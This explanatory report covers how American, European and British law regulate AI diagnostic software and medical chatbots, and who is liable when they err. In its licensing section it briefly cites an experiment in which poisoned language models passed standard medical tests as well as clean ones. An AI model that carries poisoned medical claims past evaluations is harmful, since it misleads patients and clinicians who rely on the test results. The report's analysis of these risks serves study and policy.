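Hospitals do most of this testing voluntarily. The law requires evidence of safety before sale mainly for products that count as medical devices, and whether a diagnostic program counts depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

### Intended use

American, European and British law define a medical device by its purpose, which can include diagnosing disease. To determine that purpose, regulators look first at the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a machine that records electrical activity in the brain, which its maker, BioSemi, did not sell for medical use. The court ruled that such a machine is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if a doctor could use it for one.

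Two programs can give the same medical advice under different rules. Suppose someone reports a swollen, painful calf, and both Ada and ChatGPT Health reply that it could be a blood clot and that the person should see a doctor today. Ada is a symptom-checking app whose maker sells it for this purpose and holds a European medical device certificate. ChatGPT Health carries the disclaimer "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", as Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) notes. If regulators accept the disclaimer, OpenAI needs no medical device approval to give the same advice.

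A disclaimer does not always exempt a chatbot from regulation, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also infer a maker's intention from the product's design and how the company sells it. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that OpenAI's stated purpose is not enough to escape regulation. However, commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive. Europe has a similar gap. Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025) contrasts certified medical chatbots with general ones that people increasingly use for tasks such as summarizing medical records.

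Regulators have a reasonable case for judging products by intended use, because a general model also writes poems and computer code, and no agency could test every use that customers find for it. But the rule discourages companies from being honest about diagnosis. A company that tests its chatbot on patients and advertises the results invites regulation that it might have avoided by not mentioning diagnosis.

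### The American exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance, which a consulting firm has transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
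2. It displays or analyzes medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation on January 6, 2026, and reissued the guidance on January 29. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis instead of a list failed the third condition. Such software still fails it, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate."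 The agency also made the changes without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

The table applies the test to several uses of the same model. It draws on the guidance and on a March presentation by FDA staff, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
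|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives a doctor one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Bases that diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources | A regulated device |
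| Also reads the patient's scan | A regulated device |
| Raises an alarm about a possible stroke or sepsis | A regulated device |
| Advises a patient directly | A device, though the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products |

The third row of this test comes closest to a rule about unreliable text. The FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies, guidelines, textbooks and other information that someone has independently verified as accurate. A tool that retrieved wellness blogs to support a diagnosis would fail the test. But the *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania, the invented eye disease, was a peer-reviewed study, so a tool that retrieved it might have passed until the journal retracted it.

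It is also unclear whether a model's training corpus counts as information the software uses. The FDA describes the second condition in terms of inputs, which suggests that it covers patient records and retrieved documents. If the condition also covered pretraining text, hardly any general language model could meet it, because nobody can verify every web page such a model learned from. FDA staff said in March that software built on a language model may meet the fourth condition if it allows independent review, but they did not discuss training text.

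The fourth condition relies on clinicians to catch errors. The FDA recognizes automation bias and treats urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption because clinicians have too little time to check. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse with flawed advice, so more time alone evidently does not ensure independent judgment.

### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative diagnostic tool

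A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was "generative AI-enabled". This seems to conflict with the clearance of UpDoc, an app that uses a language model to talk to patients with diabetes. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA's public database lists UpDoc as cleared on December 23, 2025.

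Different definitions may explain the conflict. The FDA counts a device as generative only if a generative model is integral to its output or functionality, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In UpDoc, the language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan from the patient's doctor, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains. Either way, UpDoc manages a known disease rather than diagnosing one.

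In September the FDA cleared DeepHealth's software for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. The company built it on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The software marks suspicious areas and is not a chatbot. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to generative tools that draft X-ray reports, including Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. This status speeds up development and review but does not let companies sell the tools (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

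On August 18 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A law firm's article, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices.

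FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules, and the agency says on the paper's official page that it has not addressed whether it would need new legal powers. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On November 3, the FDA was still planning its policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

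### State laws and pilots

American states license doctors and decide what counts as practicing medicine. FDA clearance does not remove those requirements, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes in its account of UpDoc.

Since January 2026 California has barred AI products from using titles or wording that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. An earlier California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Texas has let practitioners use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they review the records it produces and tell the patient. Illinois prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own in mental health care. None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for the AI.

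Utah has gone further in letting AI act. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes addictive painkillers. Renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen is much easier than diagnosing a new illness, so even good results would be little evidence that AI can diagnose patients on its own.

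The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data on real patients without the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone, according to MedTech Dive.

State laws may face a federal challenge. In late 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules that his administration considers "onerous" (Scot Scoop's *California steps up with new healthcare AI regulation for the new year*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so removing these rules would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

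### The European Union

Two sets of European rules apply to diagnostic AI. Under one, the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis normally belongs to Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Its maker then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to inspect devices. A notified body certified a2z-Drafter, which helps radiologists detect abnormalities on CT scans and draft reports, as a Class IIb device. The product has no FDA clearance, according to a November release from the company a2z Radiology AI.

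The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, human oversight and controls on training data. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs outside certification. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a political agreement of May 7, 2026, settled any doubt about this. Manufacturers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. Lawmakers gave machinery such an exemption but refused one for medical devices, a decision MedTech Europe complains about in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

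The agreement became the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. For AI in medical devices, they now begin on August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027. For stand-alone uses that the AI Act lists separately, they begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the December 2027 date applies to some medical software. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

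A general chatbot without a medical purpose normally falls outside both the device rules and the high-risk duties. But once the high-risk duties apply, a company that turns a general model into a diagnostic product will take on a provider's duties. A clinic that sells food-sensitivity panels could take on these duties by instructing a rented model to diagnose intolerances.

### The United Kingdom

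Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also looks first at intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims it can be used for them. A general model without such claims is unlikely to be one. The MHRA held a workshop on the scope of intended purpose in February 2026, as part of its AI Airlock testing program (MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*).

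Of the 761 responses to a national commission's call for evidence on AI in healthcare, 73% disagreed that the current regulatory framework is sufficient (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). People chose whether to respond, so the figure does not measure opinion among doctors or patients generally.

The commission published its recommendations on September 10. It recommended authorizing new AI in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on learner drivers' cars. It also recommended continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These recommendations are not law, and the government will respond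 to them separately, according to the official page for the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### What the law requires of training text

The EU has the strongest rule on training data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This requirement applies to medical devices from August 2028. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) notes that the AI Act addresses training data more explicitly than the medical device rules do.

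The rule will be hard to apply to a device built on another company's language model, because the device maker can check its own fine-tuning examples but usually cannot inspect the pretraining corpus. The model's developer must tell the device maker what types of data it used, where they came from and how it curated them. It must also publish a general summary of its training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already filed theirs. Neither duty requires the developer to remove false medical claims or retracted papers.

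American rules deal mainly with disclosure. To help software qualify for the Cures Act exemption, the FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind it, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their patients. Its August paper suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information with the agency, which would keep it confidential, even from doctors and outside researchers. A health department rule requires suppliers of certified electronic records to give customers details of the training data behind their predictive tools, but in December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement.

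Most of these provisions concern whether data represent all groups of patients. This is also a central concern of JCOTS's *Limited Study*, a report for a Virginia legislative commission, though the report mentions errors in clinical records too. A corpus could represent every group well and still contain thousands of pages promoting adrenal fatigue.

### Liability of clinicians and hospitals

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must normally show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent clinician would have provided, and that this caused the injury. Following a model's advice is no defense if a competent clinician would have rejected it. A clinician who ignores correct advice is not automatically negligent, because they may have had good reasons. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for decisions they make with AI.

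Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for missing a diagnosis if the doctor overruled an AI that got it right. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults each considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a lung cancer. Among those given the brain case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 56% if the radiologist had used no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. The lawsuits were hypothetical, but the result suggests that fear of being sued could encourage clinicians to defer to an AI. Writing down the reason for rejecting its advice would help a clinician in court and might also improve the decision.

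A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an AI system without testing it or by leaving it on after staff report dangerous errors. A patient's lawyer can cite voluntary guidance, such as the Joint Commission's, as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

### Liability of developers

Developers of tools for clinicians can argue that a trained professional stood between their product and the patient. Developers can't make that argument when a chatbot advises a patient directly, but courts have been reluctant to treat false information as a defective product, which makes it harder for the patient to hold them liable.

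In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

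A chatbot is harder to classify because it is software that composes an answer for one person. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge allowed the claims only so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that distinction. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California on similar grounds.

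Neither case concerns a diagnosis, but a court could decide a diagnosis case on the same distinction between design and ideas. Under the *Winter* reasoning, a patient harmed by a quack diagnosis would have a weak claim if they complained only that a sentence was false. The claim would be stronger if the patient could show that the developer could have used a practical, safer design, such as asking about symptoms first or excluding sellers' pages from search.

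Companies may also be liable for what they promise. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' conditions. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measured accuracy. The same year a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic whose chatbot misdescribes a test.

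A new Product Liability Directive gives European patients a clearer route to compensation. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product if a company puts it on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help a patient who has no access to the training corpus or the record of what a chatbot retrieved. But the directive does not treat information itself as a product, so companies may again use the argument from the horseradish case.

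### Proposals to license AI or extend malpractice law

Some researchers, including Eric Bressman and colleagues in 2025, have proposed regulating clinical AI more like a doctor than a device. A system would pass examinations, work under supervision within a limited scope, undergo periodic reassessment and lose its license if it performed badly. The FDA is considering a less formal "competency-based approach" that borrows from how clinicians earn their credentials, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The approach would combine benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use.

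Licensing AI models as doctors are licensed is attractive because nobody can test a general model on every possible input, and medicine already has ways to judge people who can't be tested on every case. But passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. A doctor who passes has usually learned to be suspicious of an unknown disease, while the poisoned models in the New York University experiment did about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. In the Oxford trial, models' exam scores also failed to predict how well people did when using them. A licensing exam would therefore need to include false premises and invented diseases and test how real users do with the model's help. Regulators would also have to decide which updates require a new exam.

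Licensing would also not cover general chatbots unless lawmakers abandoned intended use as the test. If they required a license for every system that answers health questions, some companies might stop their systems from answering them, which would harm people who have no doctor to ask.

The other proposal is to hold developers to a duty like a doctor's, as DeVerna and colleagues urge policymakers to consider. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 shows the case for it. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

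B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that each year better follow-up questions would cost a developer $2 million and prevent 20 serious injuries, each causing $500,000 of harm. The developer should pay for the questions because they would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A clinic with one ten-thousandth of the users would prevent only $1,000 of expected harm a year, so it could not justify building the safeguard itself. The developer also has the conversation records needed to find an error.

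The main objection is that malpractice law judges each case separately. A model might help far more patients than it harms but make a few mistakes that no doctor would make. Its developer would pay damages for those mistakes and get no credit for the patients the model helped. The developer might respond by making the model send everyone to a doctor, as some physicians order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Patients would also still have to prove that the model's answer caused their injury, which would have been difficult in the bromide case because the doctors never obtained the conversation.

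Stricter approval could make developers harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Manufacturers generally don't have this protection for devices that reach the market through the easier route, by being shown to resemble an existing product. If Congress created a license for diagnostic AI, it would have to decide whether patients could still sue the developers of licensed systems.
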